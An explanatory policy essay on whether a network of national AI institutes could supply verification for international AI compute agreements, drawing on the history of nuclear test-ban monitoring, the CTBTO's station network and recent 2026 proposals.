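# Could a network of national institutes supply verification data for international AI agreements?

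## What an AI agreement would need to have checked, and by whom

Verification of an international agreement means collecting and weighing evidence on whether each party is keeping it. Monitoring is the collecting part, such as reading a seismometer, visiting a plant or buying satellite pictures. Somebody then has to weigh the evidence, for example to decide whether a tremor was an earthquake or a bomb. States have verified agreements on nuclear weapons and nuclear material for more than half a century, and much of their evidence comes from stations, laboratories and accounts that national bodies maintain under common rules.

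Advanced AI has no such agreement or system, but it does have the beginnings of the national bodies in the technical institutes that several governments have set up to test AI models. Whether a network of these institutes could supply the evidence for an AI agreement depends first on what would need to be checked.

### Why rivals want to look before they promise

Two rival states may both prefer a slow, careful AI race to a fast one, but each would do best by racing while the other holds back, and worst by holding back alone. If neither can see what the other is doing, each is better off racing whatever the other does, so both race and get the outcome they like less. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, uses this prisoner's dilemma to explain why states can fail to reach a deal that all of them want. If a state could discover cheating in time to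 respond, it would risk much less by signing, and the other side would gain less by cheating. The paper's historical example is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which the United States and the Soviet Union concluded after new methods of verifying missiles had widened the realistic options for arms control.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out a further reason for a state to hesitate to take AI precautions on its own, which is that some of the dangers cross borders. If a badly secured AI system anywhere would help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction, a state that acts alone bears the burden of its precautions and stays almost as exposed as before.

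But any evidence a state provides to prove that it is keeping an agreement is also available to its rivals' intelligence services. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and treat it as the central political difficulty for some AI agreements. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, warns that even the location or capacity of computing hardware could reveal something of strategic value. A state may therefore refuse to sign because it can't check whether others are complying, or because inspections would reveal more than it is willing to share.

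### Correct and complete

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting, inspection and measurement, together called safeguards, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Its inspectors assess each state's declaration for correctness, meaning that what the state declares is true, and completeness, meaning that the state has left nothing relevant undeclared.

The correctness of a declaration is much easier to check than its completeness, because inspectors can go to the declared place and count. Even many clean inspections can't prove that no hidden site exists. After the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors found that Iraq had been running an undeclared nuclear weapons programme, some of it at a site they had been visiting for years.

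Baker and colleagues divide verification for AI in nearly the same way. They separate checking that declared uses of computing power comply with the rules from checking that there are no undeclared uses. They then divide undeclared uses into misuse of known data centres and use of undisclosed data centres or scattered collections of chips. This second division is useful because the two problems need different tools, since instruments installed on site can help only with known data centres.

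### The reference agreement

We will use an imaginary treaty, the reference agreement, as a test case. It requires states to declare every large AI cluster and every training run above 10^27 operations. A cluster is a group of AI chips, also called accelerators, that work together on one job. A training run is the long computation that produces a model. An operation is a single addition or multiplication (usually abbreviated FLOP, for floating-point operation). The agreement doesn't require anyone to stop anything, but limits could be added later and would rely on the same declarations.

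To verify it, somebody would have to establish:

- that a declared cluster holds the chips its owner has listed;
- that a declared training run had the size stated for it;
- that a declared cluster did not spend its remaining time on a run that nobody declared;
- that there is no large cluster missing from the declarations.

The first pair concerns correctness, and the second concerns completeness. Baker and colleagues note that if a party turned inspectors away, other states could presume it was hiding a violation, and that the agreement's drafters could make refusal itself a breach.

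The agreement counts compute, meaning processing power, because it is the only ingredient of AI that stays in place long enough to be counted. Data and algorithms can be copied as easily as any file. Large-scale training needs buildings full of chips, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

Suppose a cluster has 100,000 accelerators and each sustains 10^15 operations a second. Together they perform 10^20 operations a second, so they take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach 10^27 operations. If each accelerator draws 2 kW, including its share of networking, cooling and other overheads, the cluster draws 200 MW throughout, roughly the output of a modest gas-fired power station.

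Those assumptions are about right for hardware bought in 2025 and on the slow side for anything bought since. Nvidia's B200, which reached customers in volume in 2025, has a peak of a little over 2×10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic long standard for training. Developers usually sustain between a third and a half of the peak over a long run, which gives about 10^15. A rack of 72 chips from that generation draws around 120 kW, or 1.7 kW a chip, and cooling the building brings this close to 2 kW. The older H100 sustains perhaps 4×10^14, so 100,000 of them would need about 290 days. Newer chips are faster, and so is training in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the B200's peak. The treaty's drafters would also have to decide whether an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one. Otherwise, a developer could halve its declared total by choosing how to count.

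A training run's total electricity use is harder to hide than its peak power draw. At 2 kW for 10^15 operations a second, 10^27 operations take about 560 gigawatt-hours however the developer arranges them, but the developer can lower the peak by running fewer chips for longer or by splitting the work between sites. A cluster of 20,000 chips would draw only 40 MW and take nineteen months. Ten sites with 10,000 chips each would finish in the original 116 days at 20 MW apiece, provided that the sites could train one model together without losing much efficiency. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that this will be possible, and conclude that verification has to cover small data centres as well as large ones. The reference agreement therefore can't simply define a "large" cluster as the size that a 10^27 run needs.

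The threshold would also become outdated. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the compute used to train frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. At that rate, a training run that matched the world's largest when the treaty was signed would be a sixteenth the size of the largest two years later, and the number of runs to declare would have grown accordingly. Better algorithms would also let developers achieve more with the same amount of compute. Baker and colleagues point out that states could verify perfectly that a model used fewer than X operations and still not know whether X was the right threshold.

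Experts disagree widely about whether these checks can work. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, though they expect determined states to get around chip-based and device-based checks until much more research is done. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that estimates for verification built into the hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Much of this disagreement concerns proving what a computation did. The reference agreement mostly needs somebody to find clusters and add up the computation they perform, which is an easier task and of a kind that nuclear verification already handles.

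### Who does the checking

Three nuclear arrangements give national bodies a large part of the work.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 set up a sensor network called the International Monitoring System (IMS). Its more than 300 stations detect explosions underground, underwater and in the air, or sample the air for radioactive traces. Each station is usually run by an institution of the state where it stands. The International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna processes the data and passes them to all signatories, whose national data centres draw their own conclusions. Much of the design comes from the Group of Scientific Experts, which tested such a network years before the treaty existed.

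Another is a laboratory network. IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces inside nuclear plants with cotton swipes and take samples of nuclear material. The agency has its own laboratories near Vienna, but it also sends samples to approved laboratories in member states, without telling them where the samples came from. It checks these laboratories with proficiency tests, in which several of them analyse a sample whose composition the agency already knows, and it scores their results.

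The last is national accounting with international checks. In a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a national authority collects figures on nuclear material from every plant, keeps the accounts, and reports them to the IAEA. The agency's inspectors then check these accounts against their own measurements.

AI institutes, which are government-backed technical organisations that test advanced models, might play such a part for AI. The UK AI Security Institute is the best known. The institutes mainly run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do in areas such as cyber attack or biology, generally with the developer's cooperation. Some belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Testing a model that a company has handed over is very different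 from establishing whether a foreign government has left a cluster off its list. Baker and colleagues mention the institutes mainly as possible funders of research and partners in pilot projects, a modest role that they could take up without a treaty.

Companies would also have a role. In one scheme that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, a developer notifies its government or an international body before a large training run, and the firm that rents out the chips confirms the notification before granting access. The chip owner's role resembles that of the plant operator in the nuclear accounts. The scheme's weakness is that a developer can rent chips in a country that has not joined, and a network with few members would leave many such countries.

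### Where the politics stands

As of December 2026 no states have concluded anything like the reference agreement, but during the year people inside the AI companies began asking for the means to make one. On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives, published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and soon passed 1,200. The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the work of building their successors. They argue that competition keeps each company and each country from slowing down alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were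 asking for preparations, not an immediate slowdown. Such tools would be of little use unless somebody could tell who was keeping to the pace, so verification has to be a large part of what the signatories want.

The November proposals go further and would be harder to check. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had called for slower capability gains in September. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines US legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in the companies and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible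 and undesirable. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that the leading companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. The limits could loosen as confidence in safety grows (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

To verify the reference agreement, an outsider would have to find out how many chips there are and how long they ran. Altman and Brockman's limits depend on how capable a model is, so checking them would take capability evaluations that rivals would accept. For Amodei's waiting period, an outsider would have to find out what a company's engineers did with a model inside their own building for three months. Embedded evaluators could perhaps see that at an American company, but it is hard to imagine Beijing or Washington admitting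 the other's evaluators.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The charge is that leading firms want rules that suit them and burden their competitors. It has some merit, because audits and resident evaluators cost a rich company relatively little, and Baker and colleagues themselves warn that careless verification could hinder innovation and concentrate power. A high compute threshold weakens the charge somewhat, because a newcomer that can't afford 100,000 chips would have little to declare.

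Trump's own position is the bigger obstacle for an international network. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while President Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In September the two governments had announced a more limited agreement, to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Before the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the dialogue would include sharing testing methods. An incident channel carries only what each government chooses to report, and nobody checks those reports. Shared testing methods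 are more relevant to verification, since two laboratories can't compare results until they agree on how to measure.

A verification network has several functions, from spotting an undeclared cluster to judging the evidence. For each function, the agreement's designers need to know whether a national institute can do the work, whether rival states would believe the result, and what the work would expose. An institute might test its own country's models very well, yet nobody abroad may trust its results because the models are its own country's. Exposure matters because the institute a rival would trust most is often the one the host state would least like to let in.

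## Testing a monitoring network before there is a treaty

Scientists from rival states first met in 1958 to work out how to detect each other's nuclear tests, thirty-eight years before there was a treaty banning all such tests. For the last twenty of those years they worked through a standing group, which ran worldwide trials of a monitoring network that no agreement yet required. Many of the group's members came from national institutes, so it is the closest precedent for what AI institutes could do while governments are still undecided.

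### The plan of 1958

On 1 July 1958, experts from eight countries met in Geneva to find out whether anyone could police a ban on nuclear tests. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Canada sent a joint team, and the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania sent separate ones. Scoville writes in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, a CIA account later declassified, that the Soviets spent the first two days seeking a promise that testing would stop if the conference succeeded. The Western team refused, and the conference spent most of the remaining seven weeks on physics.

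Underground tests were the hardest to identify, because distant instruments can detect a deep explosion only by its seismic waves, and earthquakes make seismic waves too. One clue is the direction the ground first moves. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, whereas an earthquake pushes towards some stations and pulls away from others. The experts agreed that at least five well-placed stations had to record this first movement clearly. They had data from only one contained underground explosion, the American Rainier test of 1957, which had a yield of 1.7 kilotons (1,700 tons of TNT).

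The number of stations came partly from physics and partly from bargaining. The West calculated that it needed about 650 stations to tell one-kiloton explosions from earthquakes worldwide. The Soviets proposed 100. The West then suggested designing for five-kiloton explosions, which required 160 to 170 stations by Western criteria and 130 by Soviet criteria. The Soviets accepted the Western figure just before the talks ended. The final plan had 160 to 170 control posts on land and about ten on ships, each with some 30 specialists. Even this network would have left 20 to 100 sizeable tremors a year unexplained, and inspectors would have had to visit the sites.

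Data did settle some arguments. The Soviets had calculated from theory how far away a post could hear an explosion in the air. Three Western scientists spent a night analysing more than 200 recordings of real tests and found much shorter ranges, and the Soviets accepted the Western text with minor changes. American officials could be careless with data too, though Scoville tends to cast the Soviets as theorists and the West as empiricists. The Italian seismologist Rodolfo Console, who later helped to design the test-ban network, recounts in *The GSE Story* (2025) that the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had detected the Rainier test no more than 400 km away. After scientists protested, it raised the figure to 3,700 km.

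The Eastern delegations also offered existing national earthquake stations as a supplement. The West refused because a state could easily falsify its own records. Anyone proposing a network of national bodies has to answer the same objection.

President Eisenhower offered to negotiate on the basis of the experts' report. In his statement, reproduced by The American Presidency Project, he added that progress also depended on whether countries were willing to accept controls. They were not willing, and by February 1959 the talks had stalled over who would staff the posts. The Soviet Union had already rejected international crews on the territory of the three atomic powers, and according to N.Z. Press Association's *Deadlock at Geneva*, it now said it would not trust them even in India, Sweden or Mexico. The plan called for 15 to 20 posts inside the Soviet Union, which would have needed 450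 to 600 specialists. Nobody built the network. After a further dispute over the number of inspections, the 1963 treaty banned tests everywhere except underground.

### A standing group instead of occasional meetings

Governments continued to fund their own seismology programmes. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna report in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that the United States had spent about $450 million by 1970 on the Vela Uniform research programme, which put 125 standard stations in more than 60 countries. The United States also paid for a very large array of seismometers in Norway, where the rock carries signals from Soviet tests well. NORSAR, the Norwegian institute founded to run the array, became one of the leading centres in the field.

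The seismologists had no way to work together for more than a week at a time. Experts met in Geneva in July 1973, as they had on and off since 1958, and submitted papers to the disarmament conference there. Two young researchers at the Swedish defence research establishment, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that such meetings would never produce anything concrete. They wanted a permanent group with a political mandate and a fixed agenda. Sweden proposed this to the conference in March 1976, and on 22 July the conference set up the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts.

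Twenty-one member states of the conference sent people to at least one of the first four sessions, including the United States, the Soviet Union, both German states, India and Pakistan. Six other states, including Norway and Australia, came by invitation. China joined later, and a Chinese delegate appears in the official photograph of July 1986. Ulf Ericsson of Sweden chaired the group until his death in November 1982, and the members elected Dahlman to succeed him in February 1983. Frode Ringdal of NORSAR was the group's scientific secretary for all twenty years.

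The conference asked the group to specify three parts of an international system: a global network chosen from existing or planned stations, the links for exchanging their data, and the centres that would locate and identify each event. It didn't ask whether a ban was a good idea, so a government could send a seismologist without conceding anything about its own tests.

### Short reports and full records

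The group decided early on that each station should provide data at two levels. Level I was a short routine report on every signal the station detected, giving its arrival time, dominant frequency and amplitude. A typical station detected ten or more signals a day. Level II was the recording itself, called the waveform, which a station would send only when someone asked for more information about a particular event.

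In the 1970s, national centres sent tables of seismic wave arrivals instead of full recordings mainly because transmission capacity was limited. They sent their reports by telex through the World Meteorological Organization's network, at about 80 bits a second. At that rate, a day of ground motion recorded along three axes, 20 times a second, with 16 bits for each reading, would have taken twelve days to send, while a table of ten arrivals took a minute or two.

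The split probably also made the exchange easier to accept politically. A state revealed little by reporting that a signal had arrived at 04:12, and it handed over full recordings only for events that another state had a reason to ask about. Other states could still check a national analyst's reading by requesting the waveform. The weakness was that a state could leave a signal out of its daily report, but stations in other countries would usually have recorded the same event and exposed the omission. This partly answers the Western objection of 1958, because a state that forges or omits a record risks contradicting the records of neighbours it doesn't control.

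### The three trials

The group's large trials mostly used natural earthquakes. Earthquakes cost nothing, happen often and are not secret, so rivals could practise the whole procedure without discussing bombs.

The first test, in 1984, covered Level I reports. More than thirty countries took part, and experimental data centres combined their reports into lists of events and their locations. The trial showed that national institutes on both sides of the Cold War could deliver readings on time and in a common format. But the centres had only the numbers that national analysts chose to send.

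By the second trial, in 1991, satellite links let stations send waveforms as well, about 3 megabytes a day. Four experimental centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed data from about as many countries as had taken part in the first trial. With a centre on each side, neither superpower had to trust the other's processing. But the four teams did the same work and had to reconcile their results, and for the next trial the group replaced them with a single centre.

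The third trial ran from January 1995 to February 2000. The plan was for 58 primary stations, 93 auxiliary ones and extra data from national centres to feed a prototype International Data Centre in Arlington. Over 50 nations operated stations, provided data or sent staff. The prototype began with seismic data, then added data on underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive particles, and eventually received data from over 200 facilities. Its analysts reviewed and published 99,212 events, or more than fifty a day. A visiting scientist programme also trained people from many countries at the centre, and a number of them went on to support the permanent system.

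Governments signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, less than halfway through this trial. The prototype kept running while the treaty's preparatory commission built its own centre in Vienna, and the prototype's software moved there in a series of releases that ended early in 2002. The single centre therefore began in the United States, with American software, and only later became international. Other states might have objected if their own scientists had not been working there.

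### Two rivals at each other's test sites

The United States and the Soviet Union also ran their own trial. In 1974 they had agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but by 1988 neither had ratified the treaty, and the United States suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. The two countries also disagreed about how to measure an explosion. The Americans preferred to put a cable in a hole close to the bomb, where the shock wave crushes it at a speed that depends on the yield, while the Soviets preferred to use distant seismometers.

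In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each exploded a nuclear bomb at its own test site, in Nevada in August and at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan in September, while scientists from the other country took measurements at the site. This let both countries test on-site and distant seismic measurement on the same two explosions. Each side also got a reference explosion for the other's rock, which helped because the same yield produces a stronger distant signal in some kinds of rock than in others. The two governments agreed on new verification rules for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1990 and ratified it that year.

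The exercise took about nine months from the decision to hold it. It could go quickly because there were only two parties, the treaty text already existed, and the question was narrow. It also had an unofficial forerunner. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up American seismometers near Semipalatinsk, while the two governments could not agree on any such arrangement.

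### Did the trials bring about the treaty?

The dates suggest that politics delayed the treaty. In 1958, experts agreed on a design for a monitoring network in just seven weeks, but governments failed to build it. The Group of Scientific Experts had tested the exchange of short reports by 1984 and of waveforms by 1991, but treaty negotiations didn't start until 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

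Detection had probably been good enough for most purposes long before. PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute, notes in a review of the NORSAR history that when people could compare the array's recordings with American and Soviet test records, none of the tests was missing. This seems overstated for the smallest explosions. In 1969, seismologists from ten countries, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, thought that tests below one kiloton would be difficult to detect, especially if the tester muffled them. But they also thought that tests of ten kilotons or more were easy to detect anywhere, and governments kept conducting such tests for another two decades.

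Still, the negotiators finished in less than three years, and they probably could not have done so without earlier preparation. Ringdal and colleagues write that the negotiators used a "window of political opportunity" and drew heavily on the group's results. As insiders, they had good reason to think well of the group, but later events support their account. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3 in 1996, but the window closed quickly, and three years later the US Senate refused to ratify it. If the negotiators had needed five years of trials first, they would probably have missed their chance.

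Even a well-tested network could not bring the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty into force, because 44 named states must ratify it first and not all of them have. *Unfinished Business*, a history of the negotiations from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, attributes the delay to political and institutional obstacles, which better seismometers would not have removed.

Technical work may have more influence on the politics of AI, because an agreement would be crude without it. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, says that the tools for checking AI workloads are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites to confirm that they were off. With working tools, the data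 centres could return to permitted uses, so countries would give up much less by signing. The parties to the reference agreement would face this choice only if they later added limits.

### What rivals could test now

The verification organisation VERTIC has already considered this model for nuclear disarmament. It held consultations in four regions on a similar group of scientific experts, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019).

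The AI equivalent of an earthquake is an unclassified workload in which one side trains an openly available model on public data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a fragment of text), so training a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens needs about 5×10^22 operations. On 512 of Nvidia's H100 chips, this takes under three days and, at a few dollars per chip-hour, costs on the order of $100,000.

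The host could run twenty such jobs. It would run some exactly as declared, and in others it would train for longer than declared or hide a second job alongside. Visitors would see only the readings an agreement might allow them, such as power use and network traffic, and would have to say which declarations were false. Afterwards the two sides would count the misses and false alarms, then swap roles. They could avoid a dispute over American export controls by using older chips that both countries already own.

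This trial's main limitation is that its run would be about 20,000 times smaller than those the reference agreement covers, and a method that works on 512 chips may fail on 100,000. Seismologists could practise on real earthquakes of every size, but no company is likely to lend its largest cluster to a rival's scientists for a test.

Some of the equipment for such trials exists, at least as a prototype or on paper. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that would copy the traffic entering and leaving a cluster, so that both sides could trust the record and check it later. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two pilots. Amodo, a hardware firm, is using a single rack of chips to build a system for recomputation, which means re-running a sample of logged work on trusted hardware to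 check whether the log is true. The startup Lucid Computing has fitted instruments to racks in a research cluster and lets a government-funded team attack them. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. Lucid's arrangement is more convincing because both companies would gain from a market in verification, and Lucid doesn't control its own tests. American and Chinese teams could attack the same racks under the same rules.

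Mark Daley, a Canadian professor who advises on AI strategy, argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that trials should measure how much sensitive information a monitoring system leaks as well as how well it detects cheating. Better monitoring can also reveal more than intended, since readings that show compliance may also show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are. A joint trial should therefore include a team that tries to learn as much as it can beyond the declared facts. Daley also wants the parties to agree beforehand on which kinds of cheating they are testing for, and to have others repeat the results. Otherwise, opponents of an agreement could keep producing new hypothetical ways to cheat.

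### Proposals for joint research

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November 2026 by twelve Chinese and Western researchers, is the most direct proposal for the two leading AI powers. It examines how governments could turn broad aims into concrete claims that can be checked. The researchers discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and what it would take to develop verification tools through research that both countries trust. They note that the mechanisms vary in maturity and expect that finding acceptable arrangements will take more research, more testing and the involvement of public authorities and industry.

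Joint development matters because a state has good reason to distrust a monitoring device that its rival designed. But Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that working together could improve dangerous capabilities, help one side more than the other, expose secrets, or let a partner plant a backdoor in shared equipment. They still conclude that verification mechanisms are among the safer subjects for cooperation. (The field is small, and Siddiqui and a co-author, Sören Mindermann, also worked on the November paper.) For monitoring devices, a backdoor is the most worrying of these risks, because the equipment would sit inside both countries' data centres.

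The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity together. The institutes already jointly test AI models, so they have some practice agreeing on a method.

Others doubt that the two governments will go so far. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2026) argues that binding, enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now, and proposes that each country advance AI safety separately, in parallel. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers arms-control inspection a limited guide for AI and doubts that verification can remove the politics from the problem.

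US and Chinese researchers have so far cooperated more closely than their governments. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* reports that the US-based Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in March 2026, although the two governments were not coordinating on regulation, standards or enforcement. These meetings lack the government mandate that Dahlman and Israelsson asked for in 1973, so nobody is obliged to read the results.

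### Whether twenty years can become three

The group did no testing for much of its twenty years. By August 1994 it had held 39 sessions, about two a year. It could not exchange waveforms on a large scale until satellite links were available, and the atmosphere in its meetings did not improve until Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. An AI group could meet every month and send its data over ordinary networks, so it could probably complete the equivalent of the 1984 and 1991 trials in a year or two.

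Testing could also begin before governments agree to anything. Daley calls the seismologists' group an imperfect model, because it took two decades and had the support of established arms-control institutions, and wants short test cycles that start as parallel national or unofficial exercises. If an American and a Chinese institute each ran the same published trial on its own hardware and then exchanged results, neither would have to admit visitors. They would learn less than the scientists who visited each other's test sites in 1988, but they would find out whether their methods produced the same results.

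An earthquake in 1995 produced the same kinds of waves as one in 1976, so what the seismologists learned stayed useful. AI developers, however, replace their chips every year or two and keep changing how they train, so a method that passes its trial on one generation of hardware has to pass again on the next. An AI group would therefore need a permanent test site more than a final report. One candidate is the data centre that Harack and colleagues propose, which both sides would verify and which could run computations without exposing private data.

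Trust between participants may be the hardest part to speed up. Many of the same seismologists met in Geneva year after year, and the American delegate Donald Springer gave a reception for them all at his hotel each session. When the treaty came, a number of them moved to Vienna to run the system or sat on the committee that oversaw it. AI verification is only beginning to form such a community. About 40 people attended a workshop on verifying AI treaties, which Cankaya calls the first of its kind in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. Over 100 attended a broader meeting on evidence about AI systems in May 2026, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). A joint trial would give some of them a reason to keep meeting, and could start with a few racks of chips and a smaller budget than a single seismic array.

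## Persuading states to host and to join

A trial can run with a few willing laboratories, but a permanent monitoring network needs sites in dozens of countries and governments that will keep them working for decades. The International Monitoring System (IMS) has nearly all the sites its designers wanted, although the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which it was built to verify, has never entered into force. By the end of 2025, 187 states had signed the treaty and 178 had ratified it, but nine of the 44 states that must ratify it before it can take effect had not done so. The stations therefore run provisionally, and the Vienna organisation that coordinates them, usually known as the CTBTO, is formally still a preparatory commission.

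### How a station gets its host

The negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty chose the monitoring sites in advance. An annex lists every station and laboratory with the state responsible for it, so a government that joins the treaty accepts stations at specific sites as well as the ban. The host state owns and operates the station, but the station is under the authority of the CTBTO's secretariat, whose staff may enter to check the equipment and communication links (CTBTO, 2023).

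The complete network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 states. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 293 stations had been certified as meeting its technical specifications by the end of 2025, and eight more were installed but not yet certified. CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) reports the share of expected data that certified stations delivered in 2024.

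| Type of station | Planned | Certified, end of 2025 | Data delivered, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | 88% |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | 84% |
| Hydroacoustic (underwater sound) | 11 | 11 | 85% |
| Infrasound (low-frequency sound in air) | 60 | 54 | 98% |
| Radionuclide (radioactive particles in air) | 80 | 73 | 96% |

The CTBTO and the host settle practical questions in a facility agreement. According to the CTBTO's *Facility Agreements*, it covers visits by CTBTO staff, their legal immunities, the station's physical security and utilities, and the transmission of data to Vienna. It also exempts imported equipment from taxes and customs duties. The exemption matters because the CTBTO delivered 350 shipments to 63 host countries in 2025, and a station with a broken part may send no data while the replacement waits at a port.

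Of the 89 host states, 50 had signed a facility agreement by the end of 2025, and 42 of these agreements were in force. The states without one include China, Germany, Japan and the United States, which hosts more stations than any other country. So a facility agreement is useful but evidently not essential. It probably matters most where the host's bureaucracy is the main obstacle.

China has been slow to take up its part. It signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature, and the annex assigns it twelve facilities, but the CTBTO certified the first only in December 2016 and four more within about a year. CTBTO's *Country Profiles* now lists six certified stations in China, four auxiliary seismic stations that still need certification, an infrasound station under construction and a planned laboratory. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports that certification has begun for two of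 the four auxiliary stations. China has done this without ratifying the treaty, which suggests that a great power may host instruments for an agreement it hasn't fully accepted, though the process may take decades.

A host that runs a station can also switch it off. In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian naval test range killed several people. Two days later, two Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data, and two more stopped soon after. The operators of the first two reported technical failures, and all four eventually started sending data again. The CTBTO lost some evidence about what had leaked into the air because of the outage, but other stations had already recorded the explosion.

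An AI agreement could copy much of the facility agreement. Visiting technicians would need access and immunities, and sealed foreign instruments would have to pass through customs. A fixed list of sites would not work, because AI clusters are built too quickly. Under the test-ban treaty's simplified procedure, the organisation's executive council has 90 days to make a recommendation on a change to the list, and states then have another 90 days to object. xAI built its first 100,000-chip cluster in Memphis in about four months. The reference agreement would have to define what kind of cluster must accept instruments, and the list of sites would be drawn from the declarations.

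Another difference is that governments or their scientific institutes run most IMS stations, whereas companies own most of the largest AI clusters. A government that agreed to host instruments would need a law or contract obliging the company to admit them. The company would want a say over downtime, liability and trade secrets, so a facility agreement for AI would in practice have three parties.

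### Who pays for the stations

For most stations, the CTBTO pays for construction, operation, upkeep and data transmission. Member states fund the CTBTO through dues based on the United Nations scale, under which rich countries pay the most. A host that builds a station at its own expense may deduct the cost from its dues. The deduction can cover up to half the host's dues in any year and can be spread over several years.

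The CTBTO's budget for 2025 was $139.3 million. Its budgets from 1997 to 2025 added up to about $3.15 billion. Less than a fifth of that, $558 million, went to installing and upgrading stations, or roughly $1.9 million for each of the 301 stations in place. Costs vary widely between stations. A seismic station on land is easy to reach, but the CTBTO has had to order new cable and hire a ship to repair the underwater cable of the station off Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean.

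The CTBTO's members have become slower to pay their dues. By the end of 2025 it had collected about 84% of that year's dues, down from about 95% a year earlier, and only 104 states had paid in full. The members also froze the 2026 budget at the 2025 level, while more and more equipment was reaching the end of its life. In 2025 the CTBTO worked on 62 projects to replace or renovate equipment at certified facilities. States let the CTBTO keep $12.4 million of a cash surplus they could have taken back, and most of it went to keeping the stations running.

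The 120 auxiliary seismic stations are funded differently. They supply data when the International Data Centre asks for more detail about an event. The CTBTO pays to transmit and authenticate their data and, if necessary, to build or upgrade the stations, but the host pays for everyday operation, repairs and security. The negotiators presumably assumed that most of these stations belonged to national earthquake services, which would maintain them anyway.

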